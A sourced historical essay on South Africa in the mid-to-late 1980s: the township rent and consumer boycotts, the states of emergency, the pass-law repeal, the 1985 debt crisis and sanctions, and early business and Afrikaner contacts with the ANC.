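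A 1986 investigation led by Karen Jochelson for Work In Progress, a left-wing Johannesburg magazine, reported that average rents in the Vaal townships rose from R11.87 a month in 1977 to R62.56 at the start of 1984, over R10 more than anywhere else in the country. Most of the rent was a charge for services such as water and roads, and many residents complained that they were paying for services they did not have. In July 1984 the Lekoa Town Council, which ran Sebokeng, Sharpeville and four other townships, announced a rent increase of up to R5.90.

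Residents called a stayaway for September 3. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, about 60 percent of workers and almost 93,000 schoolchildren took part. Police fired on marchers, and crowds attacked councillors and burned their homes and shops. Fourteen people died that day. By the end of the month 90 were dead, including four councillors.

Residents had been willing to keep paying the old rent, and stopped paying altogether only after the council refused to discuss the increase. The council withdrew the increase on September 18, but by then people blamed the councillors for the deaths, and the boycott continued.

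By September 1986 Jochelson had counted at least 49 rent boycotts, which had cost local authorities more than R250 million. The boycotts were hard to break because households that withheld rent had more money to spend each month, unlike strikers, who lost pay every day. Most families spent the money, and their arrears soon grew too large to repay. The Lekoa council had issued 7,500 summonses but evicted only 27 families in Sharpeville, Boipatong and Bophelong. Despite a housing shortage, no one would move into the empty houses in Sharpeville and Boipatong, and council police had to guard them.

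The council then asked employers to deduct rent from wages. Employers refused because they did not want the dispute to spread to their factories. In April 1986 a minister introduced a bill to provide for such deductions, but the three main business associations opposed it, and the government withdrew it within a month. The workers' ability to disrupt production helped protect the rent boycott, even though they were not on strike over rent.

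### What "ungovernability" meant

In 1985 the exiled ANC called on its supporters to make the country ungovernable, but township residents had already begun to do so, mostly without its direction. By mid-September 1984 most councillors on the East Rand, east of Johannesburg, were in hiding, according to *town councils rejected*, a news report from that year. Two years later, 32 community councils and three town councils had collapsed.

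In some places residents took over part of the councils' work. People in Mamelodi, outside Pretoria, set up street and section committees late in 1985. The committees settled quarrels between neighbors, helped families facing eviction and organized the rent boycott. When the council stopped collecting refuse that December, they collected it themselves until February, when police began escorting the council's collectors back in.

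Residents also stopped the South African government from making another homeland independent. KwaNdebele, northeast of Pretoria, had about 400,000 people, many of whom the government had forced to move there. Its chief minister, Simon Skosana, planned for it to become independent in 1986 and used a vigilante force called Mbokodo against opponents. Young activists fought the vigilantes, workers stayed home, and in July the homeland's entire civil service went on strike. More than 100 people died before the KwaNdebele government rejected independence on August 12.

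Much of the violence was against other Black people. Young activists, known as comrades, attacked councillors, policemen and anyone they suspected of informing. Some killed people by "necklacing", setting fire to a petrol-soaked tire around the victim's neck. In Tumahole, in the Orange Free State, an evicted man agreed to pay his arrears and got his house back, and the next day someone burned it down. *Work In Progress* supported the revolt, but its editors complained that young people had used force to impose some rent boycotts without consulting the residents they claimed to represent.

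### Port Elizabeth and the consumer boycott

In a consumer boycott, township residents kept going to work but refused to buy from white-owned shops. The best-known example began in Port Elizabeth in mid-July 1985. The South African History Archive's *Consumer Boycotts* reprints a 1985 account by Jochelson and Ingrid Obery, which traces the idea to a group of township women, at first 150 and later 700, who were angry about police brutality and fighting between rival Black organizations. Local UDF leaders hesitated, then agreed on condition that they first publicize the boycott and draw up clear demands.

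The boycott suited the city because other kinds of protest had become dangerous. In April the government had sent the army into the townships and barred 29 organizations, including the UDF, from meeting in the Eastern Cape, as *Army called in, one black killed* reported at the time. Organizers spread the word mainly at funerals, some of which drew 60,000 people. After that, the boycott needed few meetings, and police could not easily force people to shop.

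According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, residents demanded the removal of troops from the townships, the integration of public institutions and an end to discrimination at work. The Christian Science Monitor's *S. Africa's black boycott takes hold* explained that the boycott was meant to hurt white businessmen enough that they would press the government for political concessions.

Many white shops could not survive without Black customers, who could boycott them without losing wages and shop in the townships instead. This leverage still depended indirectly on labor, because people without wages would have had little money to withhold.

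The boycott also depended on Black shopkeepers, who had to stock enough goods and keep their prices down. They stood to profit from it, and *Workers and the Politics of Consumer Boycotts*, a 1986 article in the *South African Labour Bulletin*, warns that their interests differed from those of their customers. In Daveyton, east of Johannesburg, police tried to break a boycott by turning back the trucks that supplied township shops.

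The Port Elizabeth boycott lasted four months and drove some small white businesses into bankruptcy, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *S. Africa's white-owned businesses feel bite of black boycotts*. The city's chamber of commerce called for the repeal of discriminatory laws. It also pressed the police to release the boycott's leaders, because it could not negotiate an end to the boycott while they were detained.

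In November the police released the leaders, including 28-year-old Mkhuseli Jack, and the leaders suspended the boycott for two weeks. The army and riot police left the township on the eve of a mass meeting to decide what to do next. The Christian Science Monitor's *South Africa blacks boycott white-owned stores to force change* reports that the crowd roared its approval of a further suspension. It also reports that a boycott in Pretoria had cut some shops' sales by as much as 90 percent.

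These concessions were real but local. A chamber of commerce could influence the city's police commanders much more easily than it could influence the cabinet. The journalist Allister Sparks explains in *About-turn in South Africa as business feels the squeeze* (1985) that business was still mostly English-speaking and that NP leaders saw it as part of the traditional opposition. Afrikaner businessmen had more influence but feared that public criticism would make the government more stubborn.

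Boycotts also hurt Black people. Comrades searched shoppers coming home, destroyed what they had bought, and made some eat raw meat or swallow detergent. In Crossroads, a squatter settlement near Cape Town, anger at this treatment helped set older men against the comrades early in 1986. Some employers in East London retaliated against one boycott by dismissing Black staff, according to *consumer boycotts*, a 1986 news report. When organizers started another boycott in March 1986, they threatened to intensify it if employers dismissed Black staff again.

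Jack had planned to resume the Port Elizabeth boycott in April 1986 if the government made no major reforms. In March the government restricted his movements and banned local newspapers and broadcasters from quoting him, as NZPA-Reuter's *Apartheid foes gagged, police shoot youths* reported. The boycott resumed anyway and ended only under the second state of emergency.

### The emergencies of 1985 and 1986

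Botha declared the first emergency on July 21, 1985, in the Eastern Cape and the industrial region around Johannesburg. He extended it to Cape Town in October and lifted it in March 1986. On June 12, 1986, he declared a second, nationwide emergency, which the government renewed every year until 1990.

Under the 1986 emergency rules, any soldier or policeman could detain a person without charge for 14 days, extended to 30 in 1987, if he thought it necessary for public safety. The minister of law and order could then extend the detention indefinitely. The country's highest court held that the minister did not have to give reasons, hear the detainee or allow a lawyer. Members of the security forces could not be sued or prosecuted for unlawful acts unless someone proved they had acted in bad faith. Newspapers could not report most police action or protest. In the Eastern Cape, the police commander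 banned the T-shirts and emblems of 47 organizations.

Some lower-court judges struck down parts of these rules, but the government usually reissued them in another form. In one case the police commissioner published a new censorship order at midnight on the day a court threw out the old one.

The security forces detained about 6,000 people in the first four months of the 1985 emergency. The International Commission of Jurists puts the number for the 1986 emergency at about 25,000, some 40 percent of them under 18.

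According to official figures, police shot dead 699 Africans in 1985, including 187 juveniles, and wounded another 2,312 people. By September 1986, political violence had killed more than 2,200 people in two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Marks a Grim Anniversary Today*. Of the about 380 people who died in the first four months of the 1985 emergency, the security forces killed roughly half and other civilians killed more than 100.

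The government used aid as well as force. In 1979 it had set up the National Security Management System, a secret network that had more than 500 committees by the late 1980s. Police or army officers chaired the regional and local committees, which reported problems to the State Security Council, chaired by Botha. The council could respond with arrests, or with food parcels, water pipes and other improvements meant to remove a grievance before it led to unrest.

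In Alexandra, a crowded township in Johannesburg, a government administrator replaced the collapsed council and promised to sell residents their homes. A local activist wrote in *Work In Progress* that the redevelopment was for clerks, policemen and teachers. He thought the government wanted residents who would stay quiet for fear of losing expensive houses.

Officials also used Black allies against the comrades. They gave some vigilantes money, weapons or priority for housing. They hired unemployed men as special constables and gave them very little training. At Crossroads on June 9 and 10, 1986, police and vigilantes drove out 60,000 people and destroyed their homes, although a court had ordered the police to prevent such attacks.

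### What repression could not restore

By 1988 the government had broken much of the organization behind the revolt. Thousands of local leaders were in detention or hiding, and street committees could no longer meet openly. In February 1988 the government barred the UDF and 16 other organizations from political activity. The threat that the townships would become ungovernable all at once had passed, and the revolt had never come close to defeating the army.

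But soldiers could not make residents accept the councils or pay for them. Six months into the national emergency, activists still organized a Christmas boycott of white shops, as the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. In the Vaal, the rent boycott outlasted the worst of the repression. *popular resistance*, a 1990 news report, says it had lasted more than five years and residents owed R125 million. Jochelson had already put its cost at R150 million in 1986, so neither figure is exact, but the council had clearly failed to end the boycott.

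This failure left Botha without the African allies he needed for his plan. Few residents had voted for the councillors, and many who took office could not live safely among the people they governed. The government could hold the townships by force for years, but it would have to pay for services that residents refused to fund.

### The repeal of the pass laws

Parliament repealed the pass laws in mid-1986, within weeks of the start of the second emergency. Africans no longer needed a job or official permission to stay in a town.

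The revolt was one of several reasons for the repeal of the pass laws. The pass system had been failing for years, and manufacturers increasingly wanted trained workers who would stay. But the government had known about both problems in the 1970s and had responded mostly by tightening the rules. By 1986 it also faced burned-out township offices, a police force busy with the uprising, and business leaders and foreign lenders who wanted evidence of reform. The International Commission of Jurists attributes the reforms of these years to pressure at home and abroad. The revolt therefore probably explains the timing of the repeal better than economic need does, though economic need made the repeal easier for whites to accept.

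The repeal of the pass laws was the largest concession Africans had won since the government legalized their unions in 1979. Many of the protesters who helped bring it about were students or unemployed and had no labor to withhold. The repeal changed where Africans could live but gave them no vote for Parliament. Officials could still use squatting laws to remove people who had no approved housing, and the nearly six million people living in the four "independent" homelands remained foreigners under South African law.

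## The 1985 debt crisis, sanctions and disinvestment

While the townships were in revolt, foreign banks stopped lending to South Africa. The foreign economic pressure of the 1980s, often all called "sanctions", came from several groups. Governments restricted trade, companies sold their South African businesses, and shareholders sold stock in companies that operated there, but the banks' refusal to renew their loans had by far the quickest effect.

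### Trade bans

Some governments began to restrict arms sales to South Africa in the 1960s, and in November 1977 the United Nations Security Council imposed a mandatory arms embargo. Oil was harder to cut off. Evenett (2002), in *The Impact of Economic Sanctions on South African Exports*, recounts that Arab producers tried in November 1973, but Iran kept supplying South Africa. Some United Nations members tried again in 1977 and failed. Iran stopped selling only after its revolution in 1979. CIA analysts estimated that by then the South African government had spent about $2 billion on strategic stockpiles since 1960, at least four-fifths of it on oil.

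The United States, Britain and France resisted wider bans until 1985. On September 9 of that year, President Ronald Reagan issued an executive order on South Africa, reprinted in Southern Africa Record (1985), and from October 1 the United States banned imports of Krugerrands, South Africa's gold coins. Congress wanted stronger sanctions, and on October 2, 1986, the Senate completed the override of Reagan's veto of the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act. The Act banned new American loans to and investment in South Africa, as well as imports of South African iron, steel, uranium, textiles and farm products. The European Community and Japan had banned imports of South African iron and steel that September, and by 1987 Denmark, Norway and Sweden had stopped nearly all trade with South Africa.

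These bans had large gaps. Coulibaly, in *Effects of Financial Autarky and Integration* (2005), notes that Americans could still buy lobster tails that South Africans had caught in their own waters, as long as a foreign ship processed them. Coal exports kept growing and were second only to gold as a source of foreign currency.

### Company exits and share sales

Foreign companies had long faced pressure to leave. In the late 1970s many responded by adopting a code of conduct promoted by Leon Sullivan, a minister and General Motors director. In 1978, 103 companies were participating. Withdrawals became common only after the revolt began. Of the 350 to 400 American companies with direct investments in South Africa in January 1984, seven left that year, 39 in 1985 and 40 in 1986. By mid-1988 only 136 reportedly remained. Barclays, the largest British investor, sold its South African holdings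 in the autumn of 1986.

When foreign companies sold their South African plants, the factories and most of the money stayed in the country. *The Origins and Implications of South Africa's Continuing Financial Crisis* (Hirsch 1989) describes the "financial rand", a separate currency for foreigners' investments that the government brought back in September 1985. A foreign company that sold a plant received financial rands, and their price in dollars depended on how many other foreigners wanted to invest. Because few did, the price was sometimes more than 40 percent below the ordinary rate. If the ordinary rand was worth 40 US cents, a company that sold a plant for R10 million might leave with $2.4 million instead of $4 million. The South African buyer got a bargain, and the Reserve Bank, the country's central bank, did not have to supply the dollars.

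Shareholder divestment affected South Africa less directly, because it meant selling shares in companies such as General Motors to other investors. California announced in 1986 that it would gradually sell $11 billion of holdings in companies with South African ties. By the end of 1988, 23 states, 19 counties and 79 cities had adopted economic measures against South Africa.

*The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) used an event study to test whether this pressure hurt share prices. An event study compares a share's return around the time of some news with the return otherwise expected. If investors thought a new divestment law would hurt a company, its shares should have returned less than expected when the news came out. The study found little discernible effect on companies and banks with South African operations, or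 on South Africa's own markets, because the companies' business there was so small. It also found weak evidence that institutions held more of a company's shares after it left South Africa.

But campaigners could embarrass a company without moving its share price. In 1986 they leaked documents showing that the Toronto Dominion Bank had offered two South African banks up to $24 million. The bank then cut its South African ties because of political pressure.

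### How the debt crisis unfolded

South Africa usually imported more than it exported when its economy was booming, and covered the difference with foreign money. In 1970 shares and other equity made up 60 percent of what it owed foreigners, but by 1984 they made up only 27 percent. Loans had replaced them, and more and more of these loans had to be repaid or renewed within a year. Hirsch gives the Reserve Bank's figures:

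| Year | Foreign debt | Debt as a share of national output | Share due within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | $16.9 billion | 20% | 49% |
| 1984 | $24.3 billion | 46% | 68% |
| 1985 | $23.5 billion | 50% | 72% |

Borrowers and lenders both had reasons to keep the loans short-term. In August 1984 the Reserve Bank pushed the prime lending rate to 25 percent to fight inflation, so South African banks could profit by borrowing in New York and lending at home. Foreign banks had become nervous after Mexico's default in 1982 and wanted to be able to get their money out. American banks also found short-term loans to other banks convenient because nobody published them. The Reserve Bank failed to keep track of what South African banks were borrowing.

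The scheme would lose money if the rand fell far enough. Suppose a bank borrowed $1 million for a year at 10 percent when the rand was worth 80 US cents, and lent the resulting R1.25 million at 25 percent. It would collect about R1.56 million. But if the rand had fallen to 50 cents, repaying the $1.1 million it owed would cost R2.2 million. The rand did fall steeply, mainly because the price of gold had dropped. Between 1980 and 1985, South Africa's foreign debt grew by 39 percent in dollars but almost fivefold in rands.

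On July 31, 1985, less than two weeks after P. W. Botha declared the first state of emergency, news broke that Chase Manhattan, a large New York bank, would not renew its short-term loans to South African borrowers. South African banks had re-lent much of their borrowed money for longer periods and could not recall it quickly, so other lenders had reason to withdraw before the dollars ran out. The Press' *Bank opts out, rand falls* (1985) reports that the rand lost 11.5 percent within hours. Another American bank followed Chase the next day, British banks began to follow in mid-August, and German and Swiss banks soon refused to fill the gap.

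On August 15 Botha spoke to an NP congress in Durban. His foreign minister, Pik Botha, had led Western governments to expect major reforms. Instead the president attacked foreign pressure and offered Black South Africans no real concessions, although he declared that the country was "crossing the Rubicon", meaning that it could not turn back. The rand fell by 20 percent the next morning. On August 27 it reached a record low of 35 US cents, and the government closed the stock and currency markets. Gerhard de Kock, the governor of the Reserve Bank, flew to London, New York and Washington to ask for help but received none.

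At the beginning of September the government suspended repayment of principal on much of the short-term debt. It kept paying interest and exempted trade credits, loans it had guaranteed and debts to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), hoping that lenders would at least keep financing imports. Hirsch puts the debt first covered by this standstill at $10 billion. The governor of the South African Reserve Bank later gave a figure of $13.6 billion, out of a total of about $24 billion (South African Reserve Bank 1997).

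### The terms of repayment

A committee of 29 banks negotiated for 233 creditors, with the Swiss banker Fritz Leutwiler as mediator. In December, Archbishop Desmond Tutu and other church leaders asked the banks not to reschedule the debt without fundamental political reform. The Anti-Apartheid Movement's *No Debt Rescheduling* records a similar campaign in Britain. *In South Africa, political change is now the price of credit* (Fildes, 1985) describes political change as a new condition for lending.

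The government seemed to agree for a while. It promised several reforms in January 1986 and lifted the state of emergency in March, shortly before the last round of talks. In June, after reaching a deal with the banks, it imposed a much harsher, nationwide emergency. Multinational Monitor (1986) reports that South African officials described the deal as an extension of repayments, while American banks called it only an interim agreement.

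GAO's *South Africa Debt Rescheduling and Potential for Financial Sanctions* (1990), a briefing by the US Congress's audit office, sets out this agreement and the two that followed:

| Period | Principal to be repaid |
|---|---|
| April 1986 to June 1987 | about $500 million |
| July 1987 to June 1990 | about $1.3 billion |
| July 1990 to December 1993 | about $1.5 billion |

Banks could charge up to one percentage point more interest than before. Under the second agreement they could also exchange frozen debt for a ten-year "exit loan", on which repayments began after five years. They converted over $4 billion this way, partly because a bank that had converted all its frozen debt no longer had to take part in talks that attracted protesters. GAO expected about $6.5 billion to still be frozen at the end of 1993.

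These terms were lenient because the banks had limited power once their money was in South Africa. GAO thought that South Africa would probably have refused to pay if the banks had demanded full repayment at once. The banks could then have sued over each loan separately and seized any South African assets in their own countries, such as a visiting airliner. South Africa paid on schedule because it hoped to borrow again. In Emerson's terms, each side depended on the other, and the banks' leverage came mainly from their control over future loans.

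### Why repaying debt slowed the economy

A country that cannot borrow abroad must earn the foreign currency it uses to repay debt. Leaving interest aside, the sum is:

exports − imports = debt repayments + other capital leaving + additions to reserves

South Africa had few reserves and could not raise its exports at will, so the government had to hold down imports. But imports rose whenever the economy grew, because factories bought much of their machinery abroad.

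Suppose a country exports $100 worth of goods and has to send $10 abroad, leaving $90 for imports. If exports grow by 2 percent, to $102, it can spend $92 on imports, or 2.2 percent more. If imports tend to grow twice as fast as output, output can grow by only about 1.1 percent before the country runs short of dollars. A country that instead receives $10 in new loans can import $110 worth of goods and grow much faster for as long as the loans keep coming.

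After a small recovery in 1987, imports rose, gold and foreign currency reserves fell by 28 percent in the first seven months of 1988, and the Reserve Bank tightened credit. In May 1989 de Kock warned that growth could not exceed 2 percent a year if capital kept leaving at the same rate. The government had hoped to soften Black political demands by improving the townships, and Hirsch thought this would take growth of well over 3 percent.

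Feinstein's *Confronting the contradictions* (2005) argues that the shortage of foreign currency forced the authorities to restrain growth, while falling investment and stagnation drove unemployment to intolerable levels. The crisis weakened the unions as well as the government, because high unemployment made strikers easier to replace.

### Estimates of the damage

The Overseas Development Institute, a British research body, warned in 1986 that one could not easily separate the effects of particular sanctions from everything else that was happening to the economy. Coulibaly collects several estimates of the capital South Africa lost:

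| Source | Period | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, in a later report | January 1985 to June 1989 | $10.8 billion | Money that left the country |
| Trust Bank, a South African bank | 1985 to 1990 | nearly $14 billion | Loans and direct investment lost, compared with the earlier rate |
| IMF | 1985 to 1991 | $8 billion | Foreign investment lost |

Coulibaly compared output per worker with its earlier trend. Output per worker grew by 2.2 percent a year from 1976 to 1984 but by only 0.8 percent a year from 1985 to 1993, which left it on average 9.5 percent below the trend. This method attributes the whole slowdown to the embargo, including the part caused by other factors such as the weaker gold price.

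He then built a model economy and limited its ability to borrow for eight years. Its output fell by only about 3.5 percent. This result depends heavily on capital's assumed share of output. The loss is 1.2 percent if that share is 33 percent instead of 41, and 39 percent if it is 70. The model therefore supports a real but moderate loss, though nobody can say confidently how large it was.

Coulibaly attributes the damage to finance because total exports and imports grew faster during the embargo than before it. Evenett looked at exports to the countries that imposed sanctions. He used a "gravity equation", which predicts trade between two countries from their incomes and the distance between them:

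imports = (1 − *s*) × (importer's income × exporter's income ÷ world income) × a factor for distance and prices

Here *s* is the share of the exporter's output that the importer shuts out. Evenett compared eight rich countries' imports from South Africa with their imports from 30 other middle-income countries. After removing the most extreme cases, he estimated that from 1986 to 1991 the United States imported a third less from South Africa than the equation predicts.

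That figure probably overstates the effect of the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act. From 1978 to 1985, American imports were already about 22 percent below the predicted level, although Evenett found that this gap was not statistically significant. If the gap was real, the later measures reduced imports by only about another 15 percent. In the same calculation, imports by Britain, France and Italy were further below the predicted level before the sanctions than during them.

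The best-known sceptical assessment is Philip Levy's *Sanctions on South Africa* (1999), which concludes that sanctions probably played a very small role in ending apartheid and that any effect was mainly psychological. Levy argues that they did limited economic damage and that years passed before the government changed course. The trade evidence supports him, but the argument about delay is weaker for the bank loans, because repayments were still holding back growth in 1989.

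### What sceptics, officials and bankers said

Opponents of sanctions made similar points at the time. *U.S. Sanctions on South Africa*, published in June 1987 by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research group, argued that most exporters had found new markets, that departing companies had sold their plants to South African businessmen at "firesale prices", and that Black workers bore much of the burden. But the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act was then only eight months old, and a CIA assessment of South Africa's economic vulnerability suggested that limited sanctions might speed up growth at first, as local firms replaced imports, before slowing it.

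Different sanctions hurt different groups. *Economic Sanctions against South Africa* (1987) predicted that an oil embargo would hurt poor Black people severely, while bans on selling South Africa advanced technology, or on buying its gold and diamonds, would shift production toward industries that used more labor. A technology ban would thus also have made it harder to replace Black workers with machines.

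Some campaigners also made modest claims about sanctions. Jennifer Davis, who had worked for sanctions since 1966, thought they had played an important part, but in a 1993 statement, available on South African History Online, she said they had not been "either swift or overwhelmingly effective".

South African officials and business leaders worried more about finance than about trade. Gavin Relly, the chairman of Anglo American, said in 1988 that debt repayments were taking money away from productive investment. In a confidential report the same year, the chambers of commerce urged the government to "encourage the process of political change" to avoid further sanctions. De Kock warned in 1989 that economic reform would be useless without political reform. The director general of finance said that if the world's banks shut South Africa out of international payments, the country would be on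 "a barter system overnight".

The banks never went that far. They kept providing the short-term credit that financed most of South Africa's trade, worth $10 billion to $12 billion a year. The American sanctions law also exempted this credit.

Officials had a motive to blame politics. Euromoney's *Backs to the wall in Pretoria* describes the damage to de Kock's reputation and his denial that the country had overborrowed. But investors also thought South Africa could carry its debt. In December 1989 they paid about 70 cents per dollar of its debt, compared with 36 for Mexico's and 23 for Brazil's. Bankers told the GAO that South Africa was short of new loans because lenders feared political turmoil.

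The pressure eased somewhat just before the government's largest concessions. In October 1989 the banks agreed to the third rescheduling, although American church groups had wanted a one-year deal that would keep pressure on the new president, F. W. de Klerk. South Africa was still short of money. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa to Pay Most of Debt* reports that the country's reserves covered only six weeks of imports. De Klerk therefore had a strong economic reason to seek a political settlement, but no immediate deadline from the banks.

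### How far unrest moved the lenders

Capital had also left after the Sharpeville shootings of 1960 and the Soweto uprising of 1976. In 1985, shares on the Johannesburg exchange lost R11 billion in the week after Botha declared the emergency, before Chase's decision became public. Coulibaly doubts that instability explains the slowdown, because South Africa's risk ratings were worse just before the embargo than on average during it. But lenders would be most likely to leave when the risk seemed highest.

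American banks left first because they could leave more easily and faced a stronger campaign at home. Of their loans to South Africa, 85 percent were short-term, compared with 57 percent of British and 31 percent of German loans. Unrest does not explain their earlier exit, since German and Swiss banks could see the same riots. Hirsch thinks the banks mainly feared for their money, but he also gives weight to the campaign, which grew rapidly after the government sent troops to suppress the Vaal revolt. The township revolt therefore made the banks' loans look riskier and also gave their critics at home a larger audience.

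The talks of March 1987 support this view. By then the second emergency had suppressed much of the protest and kept most of it off foreign television. The banks apparently made no political demands, and they agreed to easy terms.

Black resistance was only part of the cause. Capital had begun to leave in late 1983, before the Vaal uprising, as the gold price fell and the government loosened its currency controls. Without so much short-term debt, South Africa might have recovered as it did after Sharpeville, when American loans restored confidence. The revolt probably explains why the crisis came in 1985, but it was so severe because of the years of short-term borrowing.

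Lenders did not insist on votes for Africans either. In 1986 creditor banks said reforms had to satisfy Western public opinion and relieve the pressure from lobby groups. *The great trek back to market* (Evans 1991) reports that South Africa attracted just over $1 billion in new foreign funds in 1990, after four years in which lenders had almost entirely shut it out. The United States lifted the sanctions of the 1986 Act in July 1991, and the European Community lifted most of its own in April 1992. Both acted before Africans could vote for Parliament and before the ANC called for an end to sanctions in September 1993.

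## Business contacts with the ANC, the end of the Cold War and the decision to negotiate

In September 1985, within two weeks of the debt standstill, the chairman of South Africa's largest company flew to Zambia to talk to the ANC, which was still illegal at home. Afrikaner academics with friends in the government later held separate talks with the exiles, and by 1988 officials were meeting Nelson Mandela in prison. For most of the ANC's history, business leaders had wanted nothing from it, and what they now wanted differed from what the academics and officials wanted.

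### What business wanted from reform

After the Soweto uprising of 1976, Harry Oppenheimer, who ran Anglo American, and Anton Rupert, the best-known Afrikaner industrialist, founded the Urban Foundation. It pressed the government for better housing, Black land ownership and looser influx control. Its first director, quoted in Ganson's *Shared value as shared power* (2023), thought free enterprise could not survive "persistent social disruption and disorder". According to an opinion article from the University of Pretoria, the government found the foundation too critical, while Black activists thought it still supported apartheid.

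Ganson calls such measures palliative and points out that almost no companies spoke up for Black political rights. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission reached a similar conclusion. Companies had mostly protested against rules that cost them money, such as the color bar and the Physical Planning Act. Before the 1980s they usually protested when skilled workers were scarce or after major unrest.

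*Bridging the Gap* (Mitchell, 2012) describes Oppenheimer's theory that economic growth would gradually end apartheid by drawing Black people into skilled jobs and the middle class. The ANC replied that the economy had grown most between 1967 and 1976, when the government was also doing the most to put apartheid into practice. Each side was partly right, since growth brought Africans better jobs but not the vote.

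By August 1985, 55 percent of employers in one survey wanted the government to phase out its curbs on African labor, according to The Press' *S.A. businessmen demand radical law changes* (1985). They said the curbs harmed industrial relations and kept them from building a skilled, settled workforce. Then P. W. Botha gave his Durban speech. Gavin Relly, who had succeeded Oppenheimer at Anglo American, and other senior executives concluded that Botha had duped them, according to Financial Mail's *When Anglo met the ANC in Lusaka* (2022). Relly now thought that Black leaders would cooperate only if there were visible negotiations with a real intent to share power.

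When Relly spoke of sharing power, he did not mean majority rule. He told the *New York Times* that year that when he was younger he had wondered why whites did not accept one man, one vote "and be done with it". He then said, "I now no longer think like that at all", as quoted in the Mail & Guardian.

### The meeting in Zambia

Relly's group met the ANC on September 13, 1985, at President Kenneth Kaunda's game lodge at Mfuwe, in eastern Zambia. Kaunda chaired the meeting, according to the University of London's catalog entry for the minutes, *African National Congress*. Relly brought Zach de Beer, an Anglo director; Tony Bloom, who ran a large food company; and several newspaper editors. Oliver Tambo, the ANC's president, led a delegation that included Thabo Mbeki and Chris Hani, a senior MK commander. Relly and Mbeki both smoked pipes and shared their tobacco, according to a 1985 report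 reprinted in Mail & Guardian's *Yen Years Ago* (1995).

A larger group of businessmen had planned to go, but some dropped out when news of the trip reached Botha. He publicly called the travelers traitors but did not take away their passports, and his foreign ministry sent them a briefing on the ANC. Bloom thought the government could hardly charge people who ran such large companies with treason. Botha depended on these businessmen too much to treat them as he treated Black activists.

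Anglo also had reason to talk because it had to consider who would govern South Africa next. Chase Manhattan could refuse to renew a loan, but Anglo could not take its mines out of the country. The ANC's Freedom Charter called for public ownership of minerals, banks and monopoly industry, and Zambia had already nationalized most of Anglo's mines there. The executives spent much of the six hours arguing for private enterprise. Tambo told them that the state would have to take over some of the largest companies because they represented "tremendous wealth in the midst of unspeakable poverty", but he was willing to consider a mixed economy.

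Relly remembered the day as a picnic, and the ANC's memorandum called the atmosphere "cordial". Mbeki was reportedly disappointed that so little came of the meeting, but he understood why businessmen had been the first of the white elite to make formal contact. He later said that Relly had seen how deep the crisis was and knew he needed the ANC to get out of it.

### Dakar and Mells Park

Afrikaner intellectuals had no mining interests to protect, but they had taught, prayed or gone to school with the people who governed the country. Some of them met the ANC in Dakar, Senegal, from July 9 to 12, 1987. Frederik van Zyl Slabbert and Alex Boraine, two liberal politicians who had resigned from Parliament the year before, organized the conference through their new institute, Idasa. *Myths Die in Afrikaner-ANC Talks*, an organizer's account in the Los Angeles Times, describes how they found a host.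 They had earlier helped to get the Afrikaner poet Breyten Breytenbach out of prison. He knew Danielle Mitterrand, the wife of the French president, and she approached the president of Senegal.

Max du Preez, an Afrikaner journalist who attended the meeting, says the South African delegates "represented no-one but ourselves". In *Meeting The Agents Of Satan*, he recalls that both sides agreed that racial domination was the source of the violence, and that how easily they talked surprised him more than what they said. An MK bomb exploded in Johannesburg during the meeting. A day later, South African agents killed a member of the ANC's executive in Swaziland.

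The government could dismiss the Dakar delegates as liberals and dissidents, but it could not do the same to members of the Broederbond, a secret society of influential Afrikaner men. In June 1986 its chairman, Pieter de Lange, spent five hours alone with Mbeki at a hotel in New York. The same month, Tambo met British businessmen in London, including Michael Young, an adviser to the chairman of Consolidated Gold Fields, a British mining company with large South African interests. Young asked what a company like his could do. According to Sowetan's *Secret talks that led apartheid state, Struggle stalwarts to table* (2021), Tambo asked him to build a bridge to "those Afrikaners close to the government".

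Young recruited the Stellenbosch professors Willie Esterhuyse and Sampie Terreblanche, both apparently Broederbond members, and Gold Fields paid for the talks. They first met the ANC in October 1987 at a hotel in Marlow, and many later sessions took place at Mells Park, the company's estate in Somerset. *Records of Michael Young*, the Archives Hub catalog of Young's papers, notes that South Africa's intelligence service had secretly learned of his approach to Esterhuyse and encouraged Esterhuyse to take part. Esterhuyse told Mbeki this, which helped Mbeki to trust him. Mbeki therefore also knew that his words would reach the government, while Botha could still deny talking to the ANC.

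### The government's own talks

Officials had already begun approaching the ANC in 1984. Michael Savage's *Trekking Outward* (2014), a chronology of contacts with the exiled ANC, includes a report that the intelligence service made "tentative contact" with the organisation in Geneva that September. That year an official also met the ANC secretly in Lusaka at the request of Chris Heunis, the minister in charge of constitutional reform. In *Facilitation and Mediation in South Africa*, the mediator H. W. van der Merwe recalls that the ANC was also seeking contact and asked him in 1984 to help it meet the government unofficially.

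Mandela dated his first formal meetings with the government to May 1988. The officials wanted the ANC to give up the armed struggle, sanctions, the international isolation of South Africa, mass protest, and its demand for one man, one vote in a unitary state. According to the Mail & Guardian, they accepted only after several long discussions that he would not abandon any of these, and the talks then turned to the release of other prisoners. The newspaper says these talks led to the release of the ANC veteran Govan Mbeki, Thabo's father, at the end of 1987, so less formal discussions must have begun well before May 1988.

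The officials' list is good evidence of what the government hoped to get while Botha was still president. The government was ready to talk to the ANC, but it wanted the ANC to give up both its main demand and its means of forcing the government to meet it.

### Whether business led or followed

The best case that business led rests on the risks its leaders took and the contacts they made possible. Relly went to Zambia when most white politicians would not. Savage counts 19 meetings between South Africans and the ANC in 1985 and 39 in 1989. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Collective Corporate Action* says that companies also pressed the government in private, mostly out of enlightened self-interest. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission thought business pressure had almost certainly contributed to the recognition of African unions and the end of influx control.

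But business leaders usually acted after others had made it riskier to do nothing. Oppenheimer and Rupert founded the Urban Foundation after the Soweto uprising, and Relly flew to Zambia a year after the Vaal uprising began and six weeks after Chase stopped lending. Savage lists clergy, academics, journalists and officials among those who had already met the ANC in 1983 and 1984, but no company executives, though one of the 1984 meetings took place in Anglo's offices in Lusaka. In August 1988, about 40 business leaders and academics met a similar number of union and protest leaders to found the Consultative Business Movement, but Ganson notes that many more companies were still helping to keep the apartheid state running.

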